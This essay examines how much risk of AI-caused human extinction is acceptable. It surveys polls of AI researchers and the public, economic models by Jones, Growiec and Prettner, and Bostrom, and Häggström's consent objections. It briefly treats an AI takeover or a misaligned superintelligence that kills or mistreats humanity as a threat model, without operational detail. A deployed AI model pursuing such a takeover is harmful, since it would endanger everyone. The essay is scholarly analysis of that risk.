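O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) reject surveys that ask AI researchers for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), they argue that such questions treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hide how varied and uncertain their views are. Their own survey, from the summer of 2024, was larger than Grace's. Grace counters that its response rate was only 4 percent, against 15 percent for hers, while the UCL team reports 7.6 percent. The rate depends on who is counted. The UCL team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey (7.6 percent), 5,318 finished it (5.3 percent) and 4,260 remained in the final analysis (4.3 percent). Grace's 15 percent includes everyone who entered any answer, so the fair comparison is with 7.6 percent, and most of the people invited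 to either survey did not take part.

The critics tend to assume that researchers who didn't reply are less worried than those who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that expert surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The results of Grace's own checks were mixed. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply and gave higher odds of disaster. Women were also less likely to reply, but they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

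### What people expect to gain

The UCL team asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who replied, 3.4 percent named a threat to humanity's existence. Larger shares named malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) or the loss of jobs (7.1 percent). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, considers this a corrective to headlines about extinction. Karanam adds that the share naming an existential threat was about the same in universities and in industry.

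The result is compatible with the median of 10 percent in AI Impacts' survey, because a researcher who thinks that extinction has a 10 percent chance and that criminals are certain to abuse AI can sensibly name the criminals first. The UCL question shows which worry comes first, but not the size of the others. The UCL team also placed answers about alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) in separate categories. Together with the 3.4 percent, these still make up at most about a tenth of the answers.

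In the same survey, 87 percent of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. The team compared these answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, in which the figures were 57 and 28 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers, but 36 percent of the British public, thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives. The two groups disagreed much less about harms, and both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as their top three.

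O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers in 92 countries with the public in Britain alone, though their British researchers did not differ much from the rest. Other teams have found the same pattern. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts found them more optimistic than the American public, although both groups wanted more regulation. They also describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), who sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they see AI. About 41 percent of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. So a leader who both warns of catastrophe and talks of curing diseases holds a combination of views that is fairly common among AI scientists.

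Researchers may expect more benefit from AI than the public does because they know what it can do, or because they chose a career in it and earn their living from it. These surveys cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, expecting more benefit could by itself make researchers more willing than the public to go ahead.

### Whether experts give risk less weight

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring attitudes in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public to rate short scenarios such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios for how likely they were within ten years, how risky they were for that person, how useful they were, and how good or bad they were overall. The researchers converted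 the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit. The researchers then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each rating predicts the overall verdict. On the same scale, their results amount to two formulas:

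- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Benefit counts about 3.2 times as much as risk among experts and about 1.9 times as much among the public. Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts discount risk more heavily. This looks like direct evidence that experts are more willing to accept risk.

However, the different weights explain almost none of the gap between the two verdicts. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives −10.1 − 0.195 × 34.7 + 0.623 × (−5.2), or about −20, which is the verdict the public actually gave. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula gives about 0, slightly more favourable than the experts' own −4. The public is more negative because it sees more risk and less benefit.

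The weights would matter more for a scenario that combines great risk with middling benefit. For a risk of 100 and a benefit of 0, the experts' formula gives about −30 and the public's about −40. Few people's average ratings are near those values, so these estimates are extrapolations. The formulas also describe differences between people. Those who see more risk tend to judge AI more harshly, but this does not show how any one person weighs risk against benefit.

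Another reason not to treat the weights as risk attitudes is that the study did not fix the probabilities and stakes. A person who rates a scenario "high risk" may have in mind a small harm that is nearly certain or a terrible one that is unlikely. The study's description of its experts as elites who shape AI development also hardly fits most of them. Brauner and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and by writing to authors, 77 of the 119 were from Germany, and half had five years of experience or less.

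### Slowing down, stopping and carrying on

Campaigners and journalists most often quote polls on policy as evidence of the public's appetite for risk. In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 118 authors from the top machine-learning conferences and 396 registered US voters, "what should we do about risks from advanced AI?" (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). The options were to accelerate progress, maintain its current rate, slow it down or pause it indefinitely. Voters were more likely than experts to want a slower pace, and less likely to want to maintain or accelerate it.

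The same people had also rated 18 possible harms, from loss of privacy to extinction. The voters thought the harms were more likely and more damaging than the experts did, so their wish for a slower pace may not come from caution alone.

Only about 1.5 percent of the 8,000 researchers whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed completed the survey. They also had to weight the voters' answers so heavily to match the electorate that the voter sample was only about as precise as a random sample of 140.

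The two groups mostly agreed on who should manage the risks. More than half of each chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. Only about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of experts thought the companies developing AI should manage most of the risk. These answers bear on legitimacy more directly than any estimate of extinction risk does, because they concern who should decide.

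Researchers also disagree about speed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Most safety researchers answered "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals were more divided, and Field reports that "36" preferred rapid development, evidently meaning 36 percent. His published shares imply that only about 14 respondents worked in industry, so this was probably five people.

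Field's more useful result is that people's preferred speed of development varied with their beliefs about the danger. On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average agreement of 3.4 to the claim that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. People who believe this claim can favour speed without being unusually willing to take risks. Field also found that 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, so agreeing that researchers should be "concerned" commits a person to very little.

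By November 2026 researchers may have moved closer to the public. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority includes both people who would like a few more months of testing and people who never want anyone to build superintelligence, and the two groups could accept very different levels of risk.

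Agreement also depends on whom pollsters ask, even when the wording is the same. Several pollsters used the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities estimated in June 2023 that 59 percent of US adults agreed. Kestin and Soares report that a month later, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed. Rethink Priorities warned that support for the statement might not carry over to particular policies. The statement doesn't mention any drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a lead for China, so respondents could agree without weighing them.

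Americans' behaviour is also weak evidence of whether they accept the risk. In the YouGov survey, 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 85 percent of chatbot users called the tools at least somewhat helpful. One person who stops using a chatbot barely changes the risk of extinction, so using one doesn't show that she accepts that risk. Developers also argue that their own choices barely change the risk, but this is far less convincing from a company that builds the models than from a customer.

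### AI researchers are not the builders

Even perfect surveys of AI researchers would not settle what frontier developers think, because few of the respondents build frontier AI. AI Impacts samples people who publish at academic venues, where the leading companies now publish less. Portfolio reports that the survey's designers think this probably leaves researchers at frontier companies underrepresented. About 77 percent of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents from industry may not build frontier AI either, since "industry" can include someone who writes fraud-detection software for a bank.

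People in industry seem to view AI differently from those outside it. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders expect faster and larger change than most outside experts, so they may see both more to gain and more to lose.

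Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at at least 10 percent, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented.

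Even a representative sample of staff would leave out most of the people who decide whether to train the next model. A company may employ thousands of researchers, but its chief executive and board make that decision. Averages for the profession therefore cannot show whether those few people are more willing to take risks than the public.

### The survey that would settle it

| Measure | Researchers | Public |
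|---|---|---|
| Median chance of AI catastrophe | 5% in 2023, 10% in 2024 | 15% in 2023, for extinction by 2100 |
| Benefits outweigh or balance risks | 87% | 57% |
| Preferred pace | More often the same or faster | More often slower |
| Companies should manage most of the risk | About 15% | About 26% |
| Highest chance of catastrophe they would accept | Not asked | Not asked |

None of these surveys asks either group for the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept. Part of the reason may be that researchers prefer questions whose answers can be checked against events, which isn't possible for a person's acceptable level of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and later measures their accuracy, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In spring 2026 it asked about an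 AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population.

A survey team could still measure it by offering frontier developers' staff and the public the same choice. In option A, nobody builds superintelligence for 50 years and life goes on much as it does now. In option B, superintelligence arrives in ten years and cures most diseases, but there is a chance p that it kills everyone instead. The team would tell people to take these figures as given and vary p until they switched options. The switching point is a person's Faust parameter for that choice. Since everyone is given the same odds and benefits, a higher switching point among developers' staff could not come from a lower risk estimate. It could come from valuing the cures more, so the team would need to compare people of similar age and health.

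The team could test whether builders differ from the public in the risks they take themselves or in the risks they impose on others. It could add a second choice with the same odds and the same cures, but from a drug that endangers only the person who takes it. If builders accepted a 5 percent risk in both cases, while the public accepted 5 percent for the drug and 0.1 percent for superintelligence, the two groups would be equally willing to risk their own lives, but builders would be more willing to risk other people's. A third choice could replace option A with superintelligence that arrives 20 years later at a tenth of the risk. Someone who accepts a 5 percent risk only because the alternative is no superintelligence should prefer to wait.

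The team would have to avoid the problems in existing surveys. It could start p at a different value for each person, because people tend to stay near the first number they see, and state the odds both as percentages and as "1 in X". It would also have to explain the subject to people who have never thought about it, which could change their answers. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, in which Soares argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity and Kestin raised objections. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried, yet its median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine gave higher odds afterwards and none gave lower. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave lower odds and none gave higher. A different speaker might have moved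 the newcomers the other way, so the survey team should have people on both sides write the briefing and check that switching points don't depend on who wrote it.

Frontier staff would answer honestly only if their employers could not identify them, because they would know that a high switching point makes their company look reckless. There are too few leaders for anonymity to work, but they could answer in public. Altman has partly done so by calling even a 6 percent risk unacceptable, and his rivals could state their own limits for the same choice without waiting for a survey.

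## Two models of how much extinction risk is worth taking

Aaronson wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* while working on safety at OpenAI. In it, he describes his Faust parameter as the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions". He thinks it might be as high as 2 percent.

Some readers took this limit for his estimate of the danger. When the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why he thought the risk was so low, Aaronson gave an estimate of about 2 percent for the chance that the race to build AI plays a central part in human extinction. His estimate is about the same as his limit, so raising the estimate slightly would seem to commit him to opposing the race. But he thinks the race is at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and even before AI he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this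 century far above 2 percent. He favours going ahead with "extreme caution".

Aaronson arrived at his number by introspection. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate a Faust parameter instead.

### Jones's stopping rule

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who weighs everyone's welfare equally and decides how long to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person (the value of what an average person uses in a year) grows 10 percent a year, about five times the American rate of the past 150 years. Each year also carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. When the planner stops the AI, people keep the standard of living they have reached. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and chose the growth rate to be generous to AI.

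The planner needs to measure consumption and life in the same units. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average annual consumption at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. At the start, running the AI for another year brings a 1 percent risk of extinction, which is an expected loss of 1 percent of 6, or 0.06 years of consumption. It also raises consumption by 10 percent, a gain of 0.10 years, so the planner runs it.

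As people grow richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, rises. Once it reaches 10, the planner stops, because the expected loss from another year of AI is 1 percent of 10, or 0.1 years of consumption, which equals the gain.

The algebra gives the same rule. If the AI runs for T years, humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk, and consumption c grows by a factor of e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Expected welfare is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c), where u(c) is utility, a measure of how good life is at consumption c, and death counts as zero. Running the AI slightly longer loses utility at the rate δ × u(c) and gains it at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The loss equals the gain when u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ. The left side is the value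 of a year of life, measured in years of consumption.

How long the AI runs depends on how fast the value of life rises, which Jones controls with a single parameter, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. The higher γ is, the faster the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

With γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption counts as 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when ln(c) = 4. Consumption has then risen by a factor of e^4, or nearly 55. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. That takes only four and a half years. Jones's own results agree:

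| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is 5. The value of a year of life starts at 6, so the planner never runs the AI, even with log utility. The planner breaks even at a yearly risk of about 1.7 percent. Jones notes that the range of uncertainty surely includes both 1 and 2 percent, so a log-utility planner cannot know whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

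Log utility also has the odd consequence that a lower yearly risk can lead the planner to accept a higher total risk. If the yearly risk falls to 0.5 percent, more years of running the AI are worth the danger, so the planner runs it for 140 years and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction in total. Consumption would by then have risen more than a million-fold. Few people would think further gains at that level worth much, but log utility still values each doubling of consumption as much as the one before.

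With γ = 2, by contrast, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. A planner choosing between keeping today's living standards forever and gambling on infinite wealth would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction.

### Wealth or longer life

Jones then replaces the yearly danger with a single gamble at the moment people adopt the AI. The alternative is ordinary life, in which consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner accepts any chance of extinction up to a cutoff:

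| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, going from fast growth to infinite wealth raises the cutoff by only about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. The ceiling on utility limits the value of extra wealth but not of extra years of life, because each year is as good as the last. Jones describes longer lives and extinction risk as being "in the same units".

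These cutoffs help in judging the leaders' reasons for continuing. Musk puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent and expects abundance, but if γ is 2 or more, not even infinite abundance would justify that risk. Amodei's 25 percent estimate is below the 29 percent cutoff that applies if AI halves the death rate, and he hopes for cures for major diseases. In Jones's model, however, halving the death rate means raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoff also assumes that the alternative is never using such an AI, rather than reaching the same cures more slowly.

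Jones's results also depend on whose standard of living the planner considers. With log utility, a year of life for a person who lives on $4,000 a year, a tenth of average American consumption, is worth about 3.7 years of her consumption. A planner acting for people like her would run the AI for 13 years even at a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, which adds up to a 23 percent chance of extinction. At that yearly risk, a planner acting for Americans would not run the AI at all, but either planner's decision would apply to everyone.

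Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing to take this gamble, though his formula may not be reliable for them. With γ = 2, it gives life a negative value for anyone living on less than about $5,700 a year, as many people do.

He doesn't claim to have found the right level of risk. He leaves out spending on safety and the option to wait until the risk falls. He also points out that his planner treats losing 10 percent of the population for certain as equal to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

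### How much depends on one parameter

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far more cautious conclusions with a similar planner. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. With one, it might grow by 30 percent a year, but there is a chance that the AI's aims conflict with human survival and everyone dies immediately. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent, so each year of delay makes a benefit count for about 3 percent less.

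With γ = 1, this planner accepts up to a 45 percent chance of extinction. The limit falls to 0.28 percent with γ = 1.5 and to about 0.001 percent with γ = 2. (Growiec and Prettner's text gives 0.0028 percent for γ = 1.5, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 percent.) They prefer values of γ above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support.

Raising γ from 1 to 2 therefore divides the acceptable risk by about 40,000. In Jones's models, the same change divides it by seven or eight. Risk aversion alone cannot explain the difference, because whenever Jones changes γ, he also adjusts another constant to keep a year of life today worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner make no such adjustment. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which they set utility to zero. A year of life is then worth about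 11 years of consumption with γ = 1, about 430 with γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 with γ = 2. At American consumption levels, the last figure values a year of one person's life at nearly $2 billion.

If we instead set today's consumption low enough that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, the same formulas give a maximum acceptable risk of about 59 percent with γ = 1, 16 percent with γ = 1.5 and 8 percent with γ = 2. This limit still falls steeply as γ rises, so Growiec and Prettner are right that caution depends on the shape of the utility function, but their smallest numbers come mostly from assuming an implausible value of life.

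Their discount rate of 3 percent a year also matters. With γ = 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Everything after that date makes up only about 0.3 percent of the value of the whole future, so almost any earlier gain outweighs it.

Growiec and Prettner also worry that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or heads of frontier developers, whose public appearances and careers "suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk", and whose preferences would override everyone else's. They are judging from a distance, and the experiments on entrepreneurs give their impression only limited support. But if they are right, a leader and a typical citizen could agree on the odds and the benefits and still disagree by tens of percentage points on how much risk is acceptable.

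Economists estimate γ from choices about work, saving and insurance. Growiec and Prettner concede that nobody knows whether the same number describes how people feel about extinction. Someone might also be cautious in a way that γ doesn't measure, by treating a disaster as more probable than they believe it is, as Ben did with his operation.

### Bostrom's operation

In Jones's results, longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes this idea much further. He argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette. A heart patient who refuses surgery faces a small risk every day, which accumulates, while one who accepts it faces a large risk during the operation but gains many healthy years if it succeeds. About 170,000 people die every day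 from disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

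Bostrom's rule considers only the average, as Anna did. Its result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom uses a 3 percent discount rate in later versions of his model, and applying it to this simple choice lowers the limit from 97 to 44 percent.

**Safety progress.** The 97 percent limit applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 50 percent and safety research cuts it by a tenth of its current level each year. After about nine years it is 19 percent. Another year of research would cut it by about 2 percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die of other causes that year, and about four in five of them would have survived a launch. The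 gain and loss from waiting are then about equal, so under this model it is time to launch.

His formula for the best waiting time gives these results when the risk starts at 50 percent:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting is pointless if the risk falls slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it falls very fast. If the risk started at 97 percent and fell by a tenth each year, it would be best to wait nearly 16 years and launch when the risk reached 19 percent. So it would be misleading to quote Bostrom as saying that a 97 percent risk is acceptable without adding that his formula may favour waiting until the risk is far lower.

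He expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios the best policy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

The best launch date also varies from person to person. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about four months for someone who expects to live ten more years, but nearly 13 years for someone who expects to live 60. The older person will probably die before the younger person's preferred date. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to whoever is worst off therefore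 tends to make the best date earlier.

Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them. Bostrom accounts for this with concave utility, which makes each additional year of life worth slightly less than the one before. He uses the same kind of parameter as Jones, but applies it to years of life and sets it at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. This makes the best waiting times somewhat longer. In the simple choice between now and never, it would lower the highest acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 percent.

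A value of 0.26 puts no ceiling on how good a life can be, so extra years keep adding a lot of value even to very long lives. Someone who thought 40 more years would contain 90 percent of the good any life could hold would accept a risk of at most 10 percent. Bostrom considers a similar view, that life beyond about 70 adds little, and rejects it. He suggests that people think little of very old age because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study supports his point that old people value their lives, but it cannot show how much anyone would value an 800th year.

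Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves the value of future generations to later work. He also says his models do not by themselves support any policy, because nobody controls the launch date. A badly designed pause could push development into secret programmes or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. But if medicine were about to slow ageing without superintelligence, he thinks postponing the launch for decades could be best.

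### Objections and replies

Bostrom notes that the chance of catastrophe in his model can also represent the share of people a launch is expected to kill. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. Out of 8 billion people, 7.76 billion would die and 240 million would live for 1,400 years. The survivors would have 336 billion years of life in total, compared with 320 billion for everyone if nobody launched, so launching is better under the model. Many people consider such a launch mass murder for the benefit of a minority.

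A defender can reply that the launch is in everyone's interest because nobody knows beforehand who will survive. If everyone has the same 3 percent chance of surviving, each person's life expectancy rises from 40 to 42 years. But this shows only that people might have reason to agree to such a lottery, not that anyone may enter them in it without asking. Some people would also have reason to refuse, such as a 20-year-old whose remaining life expectancy would fall from 60 years to 42.

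Bostrom acknowledges the conflict between young and old, and considers whether concern for other people might reduce it. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one for hers. He thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That may be true on average, but it does not help a young person who wants her full 60 years and whose grandparents have died.

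Another objection is that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would react with disbelief rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. A defender of Bostrom's model could reply that these people are confused about what they really want. Häggström regards that reply as paternalistic, and rejects it when it means exposing people to a 95 percent chance of death.

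Many people want humanity to continue after they die, which can lower the risk they should accept. Suppose a woman with 40 years left would give her life to remove a 1 percent chance of human extinction. She then values humanity's survival at about 4,000 years of her own life. Adding this to Bostrom's simple comparison means she should accept a launch only if (1 − x) × (1,400 + 4,000) is greater than 40 + 4,000. The highest risk she should accept falls from 97 percent to 25 percent.

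Bostrom has replied to critics that the interests of existing people are only one component of his moral view, and that he finds it useful to work out what follows from each component separately. He also argues that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. Critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist. Governments do plan for nuclear waste and climate change decades or centuries ahead, though Bostrom points out that they spend far less on this than on their current citizens.

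People who do not yet exist have the most to lose from extinction, as Bostrom pointed out in his earlier work. Häggström quotes his 2013 claim that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times a million lives. On that view, waiting for centuries would be better than launching at a 19 percent risk, if waiting reduced the risk enough and did not bring greater dangers of its own. Bostrom's new paper reaches a very different conclusion mainly because it gives future generations no weight.

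In Jones's calculations, whether giving more weight to the future leads to caution depends on whether AI lengthens life. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen life, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the planner's discount rate approaches its lowest possible value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because countless future people would also live longer. In a simpler case from Jones, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to double the length of every future life.

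All these calculations also treat death as the worst outcome. Bostrom argues that the acceptable chance of building a misaligned superintelligence might be even higher than his figures imply, since such an AI might not kill everyone. But an AI, or a small group controlling one, might treat the survivors very badly. Someone who considers such a life worse than death should accept less risk.

### Interests and permission

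Such models can help check whether a leader's reasons support his conclusion. An argument based on abundance requires a low γ, and one based on cures requires a large gain in life expectancy.

Some of the models' inputs are facts about the people whose lives are at stake. Bostrom says that a heart patient's decision depends on her tolerance for risk, how much she discounts future years, whether a better surgeon may become available and how much the operation would improve her life. A doctor can estimate the last two, but has to ask her about the others. Bostrom and Jones instead use typical values from economics. These may be reasonable guesses about an average person, but nobody has tested them on choices about extinction, and some of the people exposed to the risk are far from average.

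A developer might still treat a favourable calculation as permission to launch. Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage Amodei to do so, and objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Bostrom could answer that his subject is when a launch would be in people's interest, and that who may decide is a separate question. But the surgery analogy raises that question, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if she is sure the operation would prolong his life.

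In a hospital, Anna can have an operation while Ben and Clara decline it. Superintelligence would be like a single operation on all three. If Ben refuses, either the surgeon overrules him or Anna goes without the treatment she wants.

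## Whether a risk to everyone needs everyone's consent

Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the driver asks whether he should jump a bridge that is opening, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing all four of you. Häggström assumes you would decline. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether OpenAI should release its model GPT-5.

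Häggström sees three differences between the driver and Altman. The driver knows the odds, while nobody can reliably estimate them for an AI release. The possible gain and loss are both vastly greater with AI. And the driver asks his passengers for consent. Häggström thinks each difference makes Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's, but some support this conclusion better than others.

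### Testing the comparison

Not knowing the odds doesn't by itself make a risk worse. For a driver who must decide at once whether to attempt a jump, a chance of crashing that is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent is as dangerous on average as a known 1 percent. Uncertainty is a reason to hold back when waiting can reduce it. The driver has only seconds and can't learn more about his car, but an AI developer can spend another year on tests.

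Who estimates the risk also matters. Hansson notes that for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. He imagines checking a revolver and concluding that he knows it is unloaded. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked for permission to pull the trigger, he could still reasonably refuse. People can reasonably demand more certainty when they have more to lose. For similar reasons, Häggström thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model.

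Going from four people in the taxi to eight billion multiplies the total gain as well as the total loss. Suppose everyone in the taxi has 40 years left to live. A 1 percent chance of death shortens each of their lives by 146 days on average, and they gain five minutes. An AI release with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone would shorten each person's life by the same average amount, but the gain could be far more than five minutes. The size of the group counts against the release only if the death of everyone is worse than eight billion separate deaths, for instance because no later generations would exist.

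Häggström sympathizes with that view, but he now considers it an impractical detour when arguing about AI. Without it, his comparison works only if the gain per person is small. That is plausible for a single chatbot but less so for a superintelligence that cures most diseases, since Jones and Bostrom both calculate that people should accept more than a 1 percent risk for that benefit.

The clearest objection to the developer is that he hasn't asked the people he puts at risk. If the passengers had agreed to the jump, it would still be stupid, but they could hardly complain that the driver had wronged them. Altman would die in an AI catastrophe too, which may show that he is sincere about the odds, but it gives him no authority over anyone else's life. He could fairly say that a driver can ask three people in ten seconds and nobody can ask eight billion, so he doesn't have to ask each of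 them, but he still has to ask some people.

### The same jump every morning

Suppose a passenger agrees once, and the driver takes that as permission to jump the bridge every morning on the way to her office. After 69 jumps, her chance of still being alive is just under one half.

The developer Häggström imagines, which accepts a 2 percent risk for each new model, has the same problem. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity has survived falls to 82 percent after ten such releases, whichever companies make them, and first drops below 50 percent after 35.

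Aaronson proposed his Faust parameter of 2 percent for AI development as a whole, so this is an objection to applying it separately to each model, not to the parameter itself. To keep the total risk of 35 releases within 2 percent, each could carry a risk of at most about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700. The companies would also have to divide the 2 percent among themselves, since one company could otherwise use all of it.

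The releases may not be independent, however. Suppose it is equally likely that AI models are all harmless or that they all carry a 4 percent risk each. The first release then carries a 2 percent risk, as before, but the chance of surviving all 35 is 62 percent instead of 49. Surviving them all would also raise the odds that the models are harmless from even to about four to one.

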